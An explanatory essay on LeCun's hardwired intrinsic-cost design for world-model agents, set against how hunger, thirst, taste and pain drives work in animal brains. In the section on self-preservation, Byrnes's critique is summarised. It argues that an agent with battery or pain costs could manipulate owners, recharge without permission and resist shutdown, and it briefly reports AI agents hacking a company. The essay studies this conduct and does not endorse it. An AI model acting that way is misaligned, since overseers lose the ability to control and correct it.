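# Hardwired costs in AI agents and innate drives in animal brains

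## Background: learned world models, costs and the brain's drives

An intrinsic cost is a fixed function that scores how bad a situation is for an artificial agent. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed it in 2022 as part of a design for machines that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan their actions. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the score represents the agent's "discomfort", and LeCun places the machine's "basic behavioral drives" in the module that computes it. Training never changes this function, though it changes nearly everything else in the agent, including its knowledge of its surroundings. Animals also seem to combine fixed drives with learned knowledge. A rat develops the mechanisms for hunger and pain without having to learn them, and later learns about levers, mazes and the place where it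 lives.

### How a machine learns a world model

A world model is a learned system that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. For example, a household robot with a camera, an arm and a battery can give its world model the current scene and a proposed movement, such as sliding the gripper ten centimetres to the left, and the model predicts the scene afterwards. The robot can then feed that prediction back into the model with another proposed movement, and so predict several steps ahead without moving.

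Robots of this kind exist. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of world models on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The robotics company 1X (2026) runs its home humanoid, NEO, on a world model that generates a short video of the task. A second network works out the movements that would produce what the video shows. Generating five seconds of video took 11 seconds, and the robot still struggled with pouring and drawing.

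In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict one part of its data from another, so nobody has to label the data. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used a fairly simple version of this method on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into place, without rewards or task descriptions. An encoder network turns each camera frame into a list of 192 numbers. A predictor network takes that list and the action that followed, and predicts the list for the next frame. The training error is the squared distance between this prediction and the list the encoder computes from the actual next frame, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. The networks could reach zero error by encoding every frame as the same list. To prevent this, Maes and colleagues add a second term that pushes the lists for many frames to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

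The list of numbers is called the latent state. For the household robot, it might contain the position of a cup, the angle of a knife and whether the tap is running, but none of the numbers is labelled with its meaning. To find out what a latent state contains, researchers train a small extra function, called a probe, on examples for which they already know the answer. Maes and colleagues trained probes to recover the angle of the block. Estimates from a simple weighted sum of the 192 numbers had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, and those from a more flexible probe reached 0.99. The latent state therefore contained information about the angle, but the researchers needed examples with known angles to extract it.

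A cost function that reads the latent state can respond only to information the encoder has kept. LeCun's design lets the encoder drop details that are hard to predict, which is sensible for leaves on a tree but less so for details that matter to the agent. When Maes and colleagues made an object jump to a random place partway through a sequence, the model's prediction error rose sharply. When an object abruptly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant, so the latent states may have carried colour more weakly than position.

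A single number in a learned world model also need not stand for a single thing. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left and keep a nearby knife where it is. Suppose the cup is at position 3 and the knife at position 1. One trained model might store the pair (3, 1). Another might store the difference and sum of the positions, each divided by √2, which gives roughly (1.41, 2.83). This is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs contain the same information and allow equally good predictions. But in the second model, changing either number alone means that both the cup and the knife have moved.

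*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves how far this freedom extends for a close relative of the training method above. In an idealised world whose underlying variables are independent and Gaussian, training recovers the true variables up to a rotation, and every rotation achieves the same training error. Within the class of worlds studied, no other distribution guarantees this recovery. Zheng and colleagues' method can then undo the rotation by searching for the version of the latent state in which the observations depend on the numbers as sparsely as possible. It works if no two underlying variables affect exactly the same set of observations and a technical condition rules out coincidental cancellations. The order and signs of the numbers remain undetermined, which leaves eight possible arrangements for two variables and about 3.7 billion for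 ten. An engineer who wanted to wire a circuit to "the number for the knife" before training would therefore not know which number to pick.

### Cost, reward and planning

A world model only predicts outcomes, and it can predict a smashed cup as well as a washed one. To choose between them, an agent needs a score for each outcome. Engineers write the score either as a cost, where lower is better, or as a reward, where higher is better. The two differ only in sign, so a cost of 5 for breaking a cup is a reward of −5. The prediction error from training measures how wrong the world model was, while the cost measures how bad the outcome is for the agent. If a robot predicted with perfect accuracy that it was about to drop a pan on its foot, the prediction error would be zero but the cost could still be high.

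Biologists often define reward slightly differently, as an improvement in the animal's state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined an animal's drive as the distance between its bodily state and an ideal setpoint, and the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces that distance. In the simplest version of their formula, a robot whose battery should be at 100% but is at 40% has a drive of 60, and charging to 70% earns a reward of 30. They proved that behaviour that minimises deviations over time also maximises reward over time, provided that later deviations and rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, total reward would depend only on the animal's starting and final states, so a detour through near-starvation would earn as much as the direct route to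 food.

A planner uses the world model to predict where a proposed sequence of actions leads, scores the predicted state with the cost, and tries other sequences until it finds one with a low cost. Zholus and colleagues and Maes and colleagues both search with the cross-entropy method, which draws many action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest predicted costs, draws the next batch from similar sequences, and repeats. The robot carries out only the beginning of the best sequence before it observes again and replans. A simpler search can also help. When 1X generated eight candidate videos and executed the best one, NEO's success rate at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 30% to 45%.

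In both laboratory systems, the cost is the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of an image of the finished task. With only such an image as its goal, the largest model of Zholus and colleagues succeeded in 67% of grasping attempts, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts on a real robot arm.

A goal image avoids the problem of unlabelled numbers because the same encoder processes the goal and the prediction, and rotating both lists together does not change the straight-line distance between them. Klindt and colleagues similarly guarantee that plans made in the learned latent state match plans made with the true variables if rotating the state leaves the cost unchanged. A cost on the knife's position alone does not meet that condition, and presumably neither does a cost on whether somebody in the kitchen is in pain. A person also has to supply a goal image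 for each new task, while an intrinsic cost has to work in whatever situation the robot meets.

### Innate drives and the brain

Six brain areas come up repeatedly in the biological side of the subject:

- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors quantities such as temperature, blood salt and nutrients and helps to correct them, a pairing of sensor and effector central to the account in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*.
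- The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing, circulation and many reflexes.
- The superior colliculus, on the upper surface of the brainstem, is a fast and mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats.
- The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, helps an animal learn which cues go with danger or reward.
- The striatum, beneath the cortex, helps select actions, and in *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* the chemical dopamine acts as a teaching signal that strengthens or weakens its connections from the cortex.
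- The cortex, the folded outer sheet, does much of the work of perception and planning and, in humans, language.

"Innate" is the hardest of these terms to define. Philosophers have argued over it since the dispute between rationalists and empiricists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) treats as the distinction's main historical setting. According to The Brains Blog's *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, genetic causation is neither necessary nor sufficient for innateness, so the usual definition, "caused by genes", fails. Genes contribute to learning to read, for example, but nobody calls reading innate. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, make innateness a matter of degree: a trait is innate to the extent that its causes lay inside the organism at the time of its origin, and acquired to the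 extent that they lay outside. On that view, an innate drive is a motivation that depends on circuitry that develops under genetic control. It need not be present at birth (sexual drive matures years later), and experience may still adjust it.

People also use "innate" for three different things: reflexes, drives and learned values. At the dentist, the flinch when the drill touches a nerve is a reflex, and the push to make the pain stop, by whatever means, is a drive. Dread of the waiting room is a learned value, since genes could not have encoded a fear of waiting rooms.

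A reflex is a fixed link from a sensory input to a movement. *TEVSER*, a theoretical paper on how self-representation evolved, adds that a reflex requires no learning and does not depend on context. The household robot has a reflex if contact with its bumper cuts the power to its wheels.

A drive specifies a need but not how to meet it. A hungry rat may press a lever, climb a shelf or wait by a door, and what it finds worth eating depends on the state of its body. *Internal State* gives the example of a starved fly, which may eat food it would otherwise find undesirable. The robot's counterpart is a cost that rises as the battery drains. The cost does not specify a route to the charger, so the planner has to find one based on which doors are open that day.

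A learned value is the worth that something acquires by predicting an outcome that already matters. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* describes an experiment in which two monkeys saw new fractal pictures, each followed two seconds later by a large (0.4 ml) or small (0.1 ml) drop of juice. One picture brought the large drop on 25% of trials, another on 50% and a third on 75%, and the monkeys quickly learned what each picture was worth. In the terms of *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the juice is an unconditioned stimulus, rewarding in itself, and the pictures become conditioned stimuli, which can set off the reward signal in its place. The robot could learn to give a good score to the hallway that leads to its charger in the same way.

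Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has turned this contrast between fixed drives and learned content into a framework for the whole brain. In his framework, the steering subsystem holds the genetically specified drives and reactions. It consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem (including the superior colliculus) and some related areas. The learning subsystem, which consists of the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and related areas, acquires its content within a lifetime. The steering subsystem sends it rewards and other training signals. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, people learn social deception while squirrels bury nuts because different signals train their learning machinery, which has much the same structure in both species.

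This is one researcher's framework, and other scientists have reason to contest it. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic and describes support for the theory in neuroscience, but calls it "far from validated in its details". The boundary between the fixed and learning sides is also blurred. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* cites evidence that cells in the hypothalamus change their responses as an animal learns that a cue precedes food, so part of the supposedly fixed side learns too. Researchers also disagree about whether the cortex, on the learning side, begins without any concepts.

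Both brains and machines raise the question of how a drive that exists before learning begins can come to respond to the right concepts in a world model learned later. If evolution found a workable solution, two further questions are how reliable it is and whether an engineer could build something similar into a robot.

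## The immutable cost module in LeCun's architecture

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent with a built-in counterpart to an innate drive, called the intrinsic cost. He presents the proposal as a vision rather than a finished design and claims little credit for its individual parts. He specifies precisely where the intrinsic cost sits in the agent but describes its contents mostly through examples.

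### The modules and the planning loop

The agent has six modules:

- Perception turns sensor readings into a latent state.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future latent states.
- The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy. It consists of the intrinsic cost and the critic, a trainable function that predicts future intrinsic cost.
- The short-term memory keeps past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
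- The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
- The configurator adjusts the other five modules to suit the task at hand.

The agent plans much like the robot planners described earlier, by predicting, scoring and replanning. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the plan's cost is the sum of those scores.

LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the agent can calculate how a small change in one number, such as the angle of its wrist, would change the final cost. The actor can then turn the wrist in the direction that lowers the cost instead of trying angles at random. The design also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from the environment and the agent has to act to find out what it is. LeCun's agent contains its cost function and can apply it to events that have not happened. If its world model predicts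 heat well enough, the agent can reject a plan to grab a hot pan without ever having grabbed one.

Planning is slow, so the agent can also train a policy network to imitate its finished plans. The network then computes an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost. The agent's drives shape a habit learned this way only through the plans the network imitated.

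LeCun prefers specifying a cost to programming a behaviour because a cost is easier to write and works better in unexpected situations. A rule such as "drive to the hallway when the battery is low" fails if somebody moves the charger, but a cost on low battery still applies.

### The equations and a worked plan

For a latent state s, the total cost is the intrinsic cost IC plus the trainable cost TC, which is the critic:

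C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Both are weighted sums of submodules:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each submodule contributes one drive. For example, IC₁ might rise as the battery drains and IC₂ as the motors strain. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which determine how much each drive counts.

The intrinsic cost measures only the current state. For a robot rolling towards a staircase, it stays low until the robot falls, so the critic has to predict the increase. During planning, the memory stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. Later, the critic retrieves an old state and the intrinsic cost from some time afterwards, and training moves the critic's output for the old state towards that later cost. Suppose the critic gave the top of the stairs a 2, and a second later the intrinsic cost was 9. In the simplest version,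 the training error is (9 − 2)², or 49. After enough falls, real or imagined, the critic will give the top of the stairs a score close to 9.

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and the critic's predictions to fear and elation. He concludes that agents of this type will inevitably have an equivalent of emotions. The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) use changes in the critic to represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. The agent could therefore acquire new tastes while its intrinsic cost stayed the same.

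For an example of a full planning step, imagine a household robot with 20% of its battery left, in a kitchen where a person's fingers are stuck under a heavy crate. Its cost has three terms: an intrinsic cost for missing battery charge (weight 1), an intrinsic cost for human pain (weight 2) and a critic (weight 1). Plan A is to drive to the charger and recharge. Plan B is to lift the crate and then drive to the charger. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the calculation looks like this:

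| Predicted state | Battery | Human pain | Critic | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after driving to the charger | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 + 14 + 5 = 27 |
| A, after recharging | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 + 14 + 5 = 22 |
| B, after lifting the crate | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| B, after driving to the charger | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 + 2 + 3 = 14 |

Plan A costs 49 and plan B costs 30. The robot lifts the crate, observes the kitchen again and replans.

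### What each term has to read

The arithmetic is easy once the terms have scores, but some of LeCun's proposed terms are much harder to score than others because they depend on very different kinds of information.

Many of the hardwired costs concern the robot's own body: excessive force on a limb, dangerous heat, chemicals or voltage, high power consumption and low energy reserves. Engineers already build sensors for all of these. A term that rewards a legged robot for standing up also belongs in this group, since a tilt sensor and the joint angles would probably be enough to compute it.

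Curiosity depends on what the agent has already learned. LeCun suggests a low cost for new situations and for actions with an observable effect, so that the agent gathers varied experience for its world model. A program can measure novelty by the world model's prediction error, which it can calculate without knowing what any number in the latent state means. It needs access to the world model or the memory, because it cannot tell from a state alone whether the agent has met that state before.

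The social terms depend on other people's mental states. LeCun wants the agent to find human company, interaction and praise rewarding, to feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, and to find their pain unpleasant. The agent has to infer joy from a person's face, voice and circumstances because no sensor measures it. The inference can be wrong, since people sometimes smile when they are miserable.

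A few terms fall in between. LeCun proposes a high cost for wielding dangerous tools, which requires the agent to distinguish, for example, a carving knife from a butter knife. Meta AI's summary of the design adds a cost for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints, which can be easy or hard to compute depending on the constraint. The agent can check a speed limit with a speedometer, but a rule against frightening children requires it to recognise a child and judge whether the child is afraid.

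Even the easy terms are less simple in LeCun's architecture, because the intrinsic cost takes its input from two learned modules rather than directly from the sensors. Perception estimates the current state, and the world model predicts future states. A gauge can measure the battery's current charge, but a planner needs a prediction of the charge at the end of a plan the agent has not carried out.

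An engineer could reserve one labelled number for the battery's charge and predict it from the power each movement uses. LeCun suggests giving the agent a separate, simpler model of its own body, whose movements are easier to predict than the rest of the world. He also suggests training extra outputs to predict task-relevant variables that are easy to derive from the data, which would make the encoder more likely to keep that information. This method may not suit another person's pain, which is relevant but not easy to derive from the data.

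Suppose that, in the kitchen example, the latent state lacks this information and represents a trapped hand and a freed hand identically. The pain term then adds the same amount to both plans, and they differ only in their battery and critic terms. Without the pain term, plan A has a cost of 21 and plan B a cost of 24, so the robot drives off to recharge, even though its fixed cost for human pain still has a weight of 2.

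Steven Byrnes raised a further difficulty in the discussion under his critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He had imagined a cost module that scores video frames, and a reader objected that the module receives latent variables instead. Byrnes replied that self-supervised learning would presumably keep changing those variables while the cost module stayed the same, and that he did not understand how this was supposed to work.

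### Why the cost is immutable, and what can still change

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to outside modification to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not explain how this would happen, but one danger is that training would adjust the cost function to reduce the agent's discomfort, most quickly by making it output zero for everything. A robot with that function would register no discomfort from a flat battery or from having its arm in a fire.

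Freezing the function rules out that solution but may leave others. LeCun notes that the gradient of the cost can flow back into perception and the world model, for learning as well as planning. If an engineer trained the perception encoder to reduce the cost, it could do so by representing an injured person as healthy. LeCun's main proposal for training perception and the world model avoids this incentive because it leaves out the cost. It favours latent states that are easy to predict and carry as much information as possible about the input.

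Immutability also preserves mistakes. If the pain term responds to screaming but not to silent distress, experience will never correct it, and a ban on outside modification would stop engineers from correcting it too. Another reader of Byrnes's post suggested that "immutable" could mean the cost changes very slowly and under careful governance, for instance when engineers release a new version. This rule is more practical but gives up some of the protection against tampering.

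LeCun intends the configurator to set the weights, since a robot may need to attend to different drives at different times. But changing the weights can reverse a decision without altering any submodule. In the kitchen example, if the critic's scores stay the same, the robot goes to the charger first whenever the weight on human pain is below about 0.27. The equations don't require any weight to stay above zero.

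LeCun thinks simply adjusting the weights may be appropriate for the intrinsic cost, but warns that anything more complex could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including the terms that act as safety guardrails. The critic can be more flexible. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. The agent's values therefore depend partly on the least developed module in the design. An engineer could fix the weights of the safety terms, or set a minimum for each, but this would make the agent less flexible.

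### Self-preservation as a side effect

Byrnes's main objections concern what the drives would lead a capable agent to do, and one of them applies even if every term works as intended. Suppose a robot has a cost for low battery, and its world model predicts that its owners might one day decline to recharge it. Removing this possibility lowers the robot's expected cost, so it might sweet-talk its owners or find a way to recharge without their permission. Similarly, a cost for pain gives it a reason to prevent people from hurting it, and curiosity gives it a reason to secure a supply of interesting activities. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals benefit from many of the same means, such as resources, control and staying switched on.

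Byrnes considers two replies. The first is to delete the three terms. He answers that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals create the same problem. An agent that wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The second reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be excellent colleagues, so we should simply treat the machines well. Byrnes answers that people also have intrinsic motives for kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath gets hungry too, but may return kindness only as long as it benefits them.

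His answer to the second reply relies mostly on the social terms, which nobody knows how to write. Byrnes doubts that a frozen classifier trained on human labels would be enough. Even with working social terms, the agent would have conflicting selfish and kind drives, as people do, and the outcome would depend on their relative strength.

The argument is conceptual and applies only to a capable agent. The world model has to predict what people will decide, the planner or critic has to look far enough ahead for those decisions to matter, and the available actions have to include some that change who controls the electricity. A robot that plans a few seconds of arm movement meets none of these conditions, but agents come closer to meeting all of them as they become more capable. Making the battery cost zero above, say, 50% charge would remove the incentive to hoard electricity for its own sake,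 but the agent would still have a reason to guard against running out.

LeCun remains unworried, and in October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with AI agents, including OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. Those agents were not built on his architecture. But Byrnes's robot would also be doing exactly what its cost specifies, so making it follow its cost more closely would not answer Byrnes's objection.

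### Planners in 2025 and 2026

According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, and raised a reported $1 billion for a company that builds world models. Fortune (2025) reported that he would be executive chairman of the company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, and that its headquarters would be in Paris. AMI Labs still pitches safety by design, promising agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are safe "by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

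The world models have advanced considerably since 2022, but the published planners do not appear to include an intrinsic cost. LeCun calls his preferred kind of world model a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) because it predicts latent states rather than pixels. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* that researchers wrote the planning cost by hand, after training, for every joint-embedding world model deployed so far. The cost is a distance to a goal state, as in the laboratory planners described earlier.

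Hu and colleagues replace this distance with an estimate of how likely the goal is to follow from the robot's actions, which they calculate from the world model's training objective. On a real robot arm, their planner completed 85 of 100 trials when given a goal image, compared with 60 for the hand-written distance. It completed 94 when given typed instructions. Although the estimate worked better than the distance in these trials, a person still has to supply the goal.

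The closest successor to the 2022 paper is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. It presents a hierarchical planner that stacks several world models so that the upper ones predict further ahead and set subgoals for the lower ones, much as LeCun had sketched. A simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a maze 73% of the time with three levels, compared with 18% with one. The cost at every level is a squared distance to a goal or subgoal.

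Their experiments also show how much a learned state can leave out. In the maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about the pose of its legs, so a cost for a twisted leg would have had little information to use at those levels. On videos of real robot arms in changing rooms, the basic training method made the encoder keep the background, which was easy to predict, and discard the moving arm, and planning performance fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to infer the robot's action from each pair of consecutive states, which forced the encoder to keep information about the arm.

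The usual distance also measures only the end of the plan. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes the official planners for two such models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which compare only the last of six predicted states with the goal. LeCun's formula adds up the cost of every state in the plan. If a robot bumped into somebody while fetching a cup, his formula could include the collision, whereas a distance measured at the end would reflect only the collision's effect on the final state.

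Other researchers have built partial counterparts to the rest of the cost module. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains latent states so that the distance between two of them reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. This distance resembles a critic, but it estimates progress towards a supplied goal rather than future discomfort. Some planners also add a penalty for uncertain predictions. Curiosity is still missing. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), no current JEPA world model computes the value of visiting states to learn about them.

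*JEPA-Shield* (2026) comes closest to a guardrail by adding safety checks to a frozen world model. The paper notes that latent states may not expose the physical quantities on which safety limits depend, such as the distance to an obstacle. It therefore trains one extra model to recover relative motion from the predicted latent states and another to map the unsafe regions of the current scene. These models are learned readouts rather than hardwired costs, and their outputs can be wrong if the world model mispredicts the future or the readout misinterprets the prediction.

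## How hunger, thirst and pain work as hardwired drives

LeCun modelled the intrinsic cost on drives such as pain and hunger. Neuroscientists have traced hunger from blood chemistry to behaviour, and they can switch it on and off in living mice. The sensor that starts this chain works without any concept of food, but the animal has to learn a good deal before the sensor is much use.

### The hunger neurons

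A small population of cells in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, produces much of an animal's hunger. They are called AgRP neurons after agouti-related peptide, one of the chemicals they release. One of their functions is to track how much energy the body has available. The review *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* describes how leptin, a hormone secreted by fat cells, lowers the neurons' activity, so an animal that has lost its fat also loses this inhibition. Ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, and low blood glucose raise their activity, according to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*. The neurons themselves have leptin receptors, so genes can build this part of the circuit without any information about what food looks like.

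Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, gave AgRP neurons an artificial receptor that responds only to an otherwise inert drug. After an injection of the drug, well-fed mice ate nearly four times as much as controls in the first half hour, at a time of day when mice normally don't eat. When each successive pellet required more nose pokes (one, then four, then seven), the stimulated mice kept working up to about the same number of pokes per pellet as mice that had fasted. They searched and dug for hours if the cage contained no food, but this extra activity disappeared when food was present. A second version of the receptor silenced the neurons, and mice that received it ate less at the start of the night, when they usually eat most.

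Other researchers used light instead of a drug and found that activating only 800 of the neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice chose food over water without training.

Destroying AgRP neurons has very different effects at different ages. In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005) bred mice whose AgRP neurons were vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. Within a week of a single injection of the toxin, adults were eating less than a fifth of their normal amount, and they lost about 20% of their body weight. They drank more water than before, so they could still reach the feeding tubes and lick. Liquid food delivered to the stomach kept them alive.

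In newborn mice, the same toxin killed about 85% of the AgRP neurons, but the mice grew up to eat as much as controls and weighed only about 11% less. Five of seven also survived a second dose as adults, which suggests that in most of them other circuits, rather than the few remaining AgRP neurons, had taken over driving feeding. The hypothalamus can evidently reorganise itself early in life.

Newborns may rely less on hunger neurons for feeding. Some of the neurons' outgoing connections form only about a week after birth, and when researchers activated the neurons in very young pups, the pups cried more but drank no more milk. Science Connected Magazine's *New Evidence Links Hunger Neurons to Social Needs in Early Life* describes 2025 work in which the neurons also responded when young mice were left alone, a response that disappeared by adulthood.

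### An unpleasant signal

Hunger could make an animal eat by making food more attractive or by making it unpleasant not to have eaten. Betley and colleagues (2015) tested the second possibility in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*. They paired a flavour or a place with either activating or silencing AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, and later let the mice choose. The mice avoided flavours and places paired with activation and preferred those paired with silencing. AgRP activity therefore behaves like a cost that the animal learns to reduce.

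The stimulation in such experiments is often unnaturally strong. Reviewers of *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* pointed out that most studies using light stimulate the neurons at 20 pulses per second, while the neurons' measured average firing rate is about 1.4 per second in the morning and 7.6 in the evening. Mice might therefore dislike the stimulation more than real hunger. This objection applies less to the silencing results, because silencing removes activity instead of adding it.

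*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes experiments in which stimulation of the hunger neurons ended before the food arrived. This timing is closer to that of a natural meal, in which the neurons are active during the search for food and mostly quiet during eating. After a single session, the mice overate the food that had followed the stimulation, but not other foods. Hunger may well both punish the animal while it lacks food and raise the value of whatever it eats next.

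*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* later described a circuit for the second effect. AgRP activity amplified the dopamine release that food caused in the striatum, but it did not cause release by itself or change the response to an inedible object or a drug reward. This is more like changing a weight in LeCun's cost formula than adding a cost. Because the change applies selectively to food, some part of the brain must already have identified the object as food.

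### The signal falls before the first bite

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) expected the activity of AgRP neurons to fall gradually as a meal reached the blood, as it should if the neurons only tracked the body's energy level. They gave the neurons a protein that glows when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in the brains of freely moving mice. An injection of ghrelin raised the signal by 71% within five minutes, as expected of neurons that track energy level.

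Then they put a pellet of chow in the cage of a mouse that had fasted overnight. The signal began to fall immediately and was 37% lower after five minutes. About 96% of the fall had happened before the mouse took its first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect, and mice that had eaten freely did not respond to chow. Peanut butter produced a larger fall, 54%.

The fall in activity depended on whether the mouse seemed likely to get the food. Peanut butter in a container that let mice see and smell it, but not eat it, lowered activity by 39% after two minutes. When the peanut butter was under the cage, where mice could only smell it, activity dropped by 12% and recovered within eight minutes. Removing accessible chow made activity rise again over minutes, whereas it had fallen within seconds.

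No hormone from the meal could have caused the initial fall, because the mouse had not eaten anything. The neurons must have received a prediction from other parts of the brain, and at least some of it was learned. When the mice first saw chocolate, the response had a time constant of about 40 seconds, which dropped to 17 by the fourth presentation. *AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals* later found that the neurons' responses also tracked which flavours had come with nutrients, and changed quickly when the pairings changed.

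The first response to chocolate is harder to interpret, because the mice may have an innate response to certain smells, or chocolate may have smelled similar to something they had already eaten. We can learn even less about what is innate from their response to chow, since laboratory mice normally grow up on it.

AgRP neurons, their hormone receptors and the behaviour they promote may all be products of development, but one of the neurons' inputs depends on what the mouse has learned about food. Suppose a household robot had a battery cost that fell as soon as it saw its charger. The fall would reward the robot for finding the charger before it had gained any charge. If the cost then stayed low, the robot might sit in front of the charger until its battery ran out. A mouse avoids the equivalent mistake because its AgRP activity returns when the expected food doesn't arrive. Reviewers of *Hunger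 neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* noted that the neurons also reactivate when a food turns out to contain no calories.

The mouse gets relief even though its bodily deficit has not changed. This differs from Keramati and Gutkin's simple formula, which rewards an animal for reducing that deficit.

It also raises the question of why the mouse goes on to eat, since the neurons that drive eating are quiet by then. Chen and colleagues suggested that animals learn from experience that the unpleasant feeling returns if they don't eat. A chemical explanation has more direct support. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes the lasting drive to neuropeptide Y, which the neurons release and whose effects outlast their firing. Bradford Lowell, a co-author of the drug experiments, emphasizes learning more. In Medical Xpress' *Scientists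 discover how hunger boosts learning about food in mice* (2021), Lowell describes the cue-linked drops in AgRP activity as rewards that push a mouse towards food, and concludes that we eat because we have learned that eating quiets these neurons.

Learned predictions can also make an animal eat when it has no energy deficit. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* notes that being in a place where the animal used to be hungry can have this effect.

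### Thirst, taste and pain

Thirst has similar sensors. Two small structures at the front of the brain, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum, lack the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood, so their neurons can sense the body's water balance directly. Both structures connect to a third area, the median preoptic nucleus. Betley and colleagues found that mice also learned to avoid cues paired with the activation of thirst neurons.

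William Allen, Liqun Luo and colleagues at Stanford studied the neurons of the median preoptic nucleus. Technology Networks' *Neurons Encoding the Homeostatic Drive to Drink Found* describes how thirsty mice learned to press a lever for water, and pressed less as their thirst eased. The researchers then activated the neurons artificially and let each press reduce the activation. Mice learned to press for that too, although they got no water. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* presents the work as support for drive reduction, a roughly seventy-year-old theory that animals act to escape unpleasant internal states.

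Fixed circuits in the brainstem can produce reactions to taste without help from the cortex. In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut the connection between the forebrain and the brainstem in rats and kept the animals alive by feeding them through a tube. Like intact rats, these rats licked and swallowed when sugar water was dripped into their mouths, and gaped and let the liquid run out when it was bitter quinine. They also stopped swallowing sugar after a meal and accepted it again after going without food, so the brainstem can adjust a taste reaction to the state of the body.

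But the same rats never looked for food, and would have starved beside it. They also failed to learn from illness. An intact rat that gets sick after drinking something sweet will gape at that taste the next time, but the rats without a forebrain kept swallowing it. Their taste reactions scored what was in the mouth at that moment, roughly as LeCun's intrinsic cost scores the current state, but the rats had lost the brain circuits that would connect that score to anything else.

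Some people are born with the opposite deficit, an intact forebrain and no pain. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described six such people from three families in northern Pakistan. They had mutations in the gene SCN9A, which encodes a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need in order to fire. They could still feel touch, warmth and pressure. All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly in early childhood, and some had lost part of the tongue. Several had broken bones without noticing. The search for the gene had started with another boy from the region, who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals as street theatre. He died at about fourteen, after jumping off a roof.

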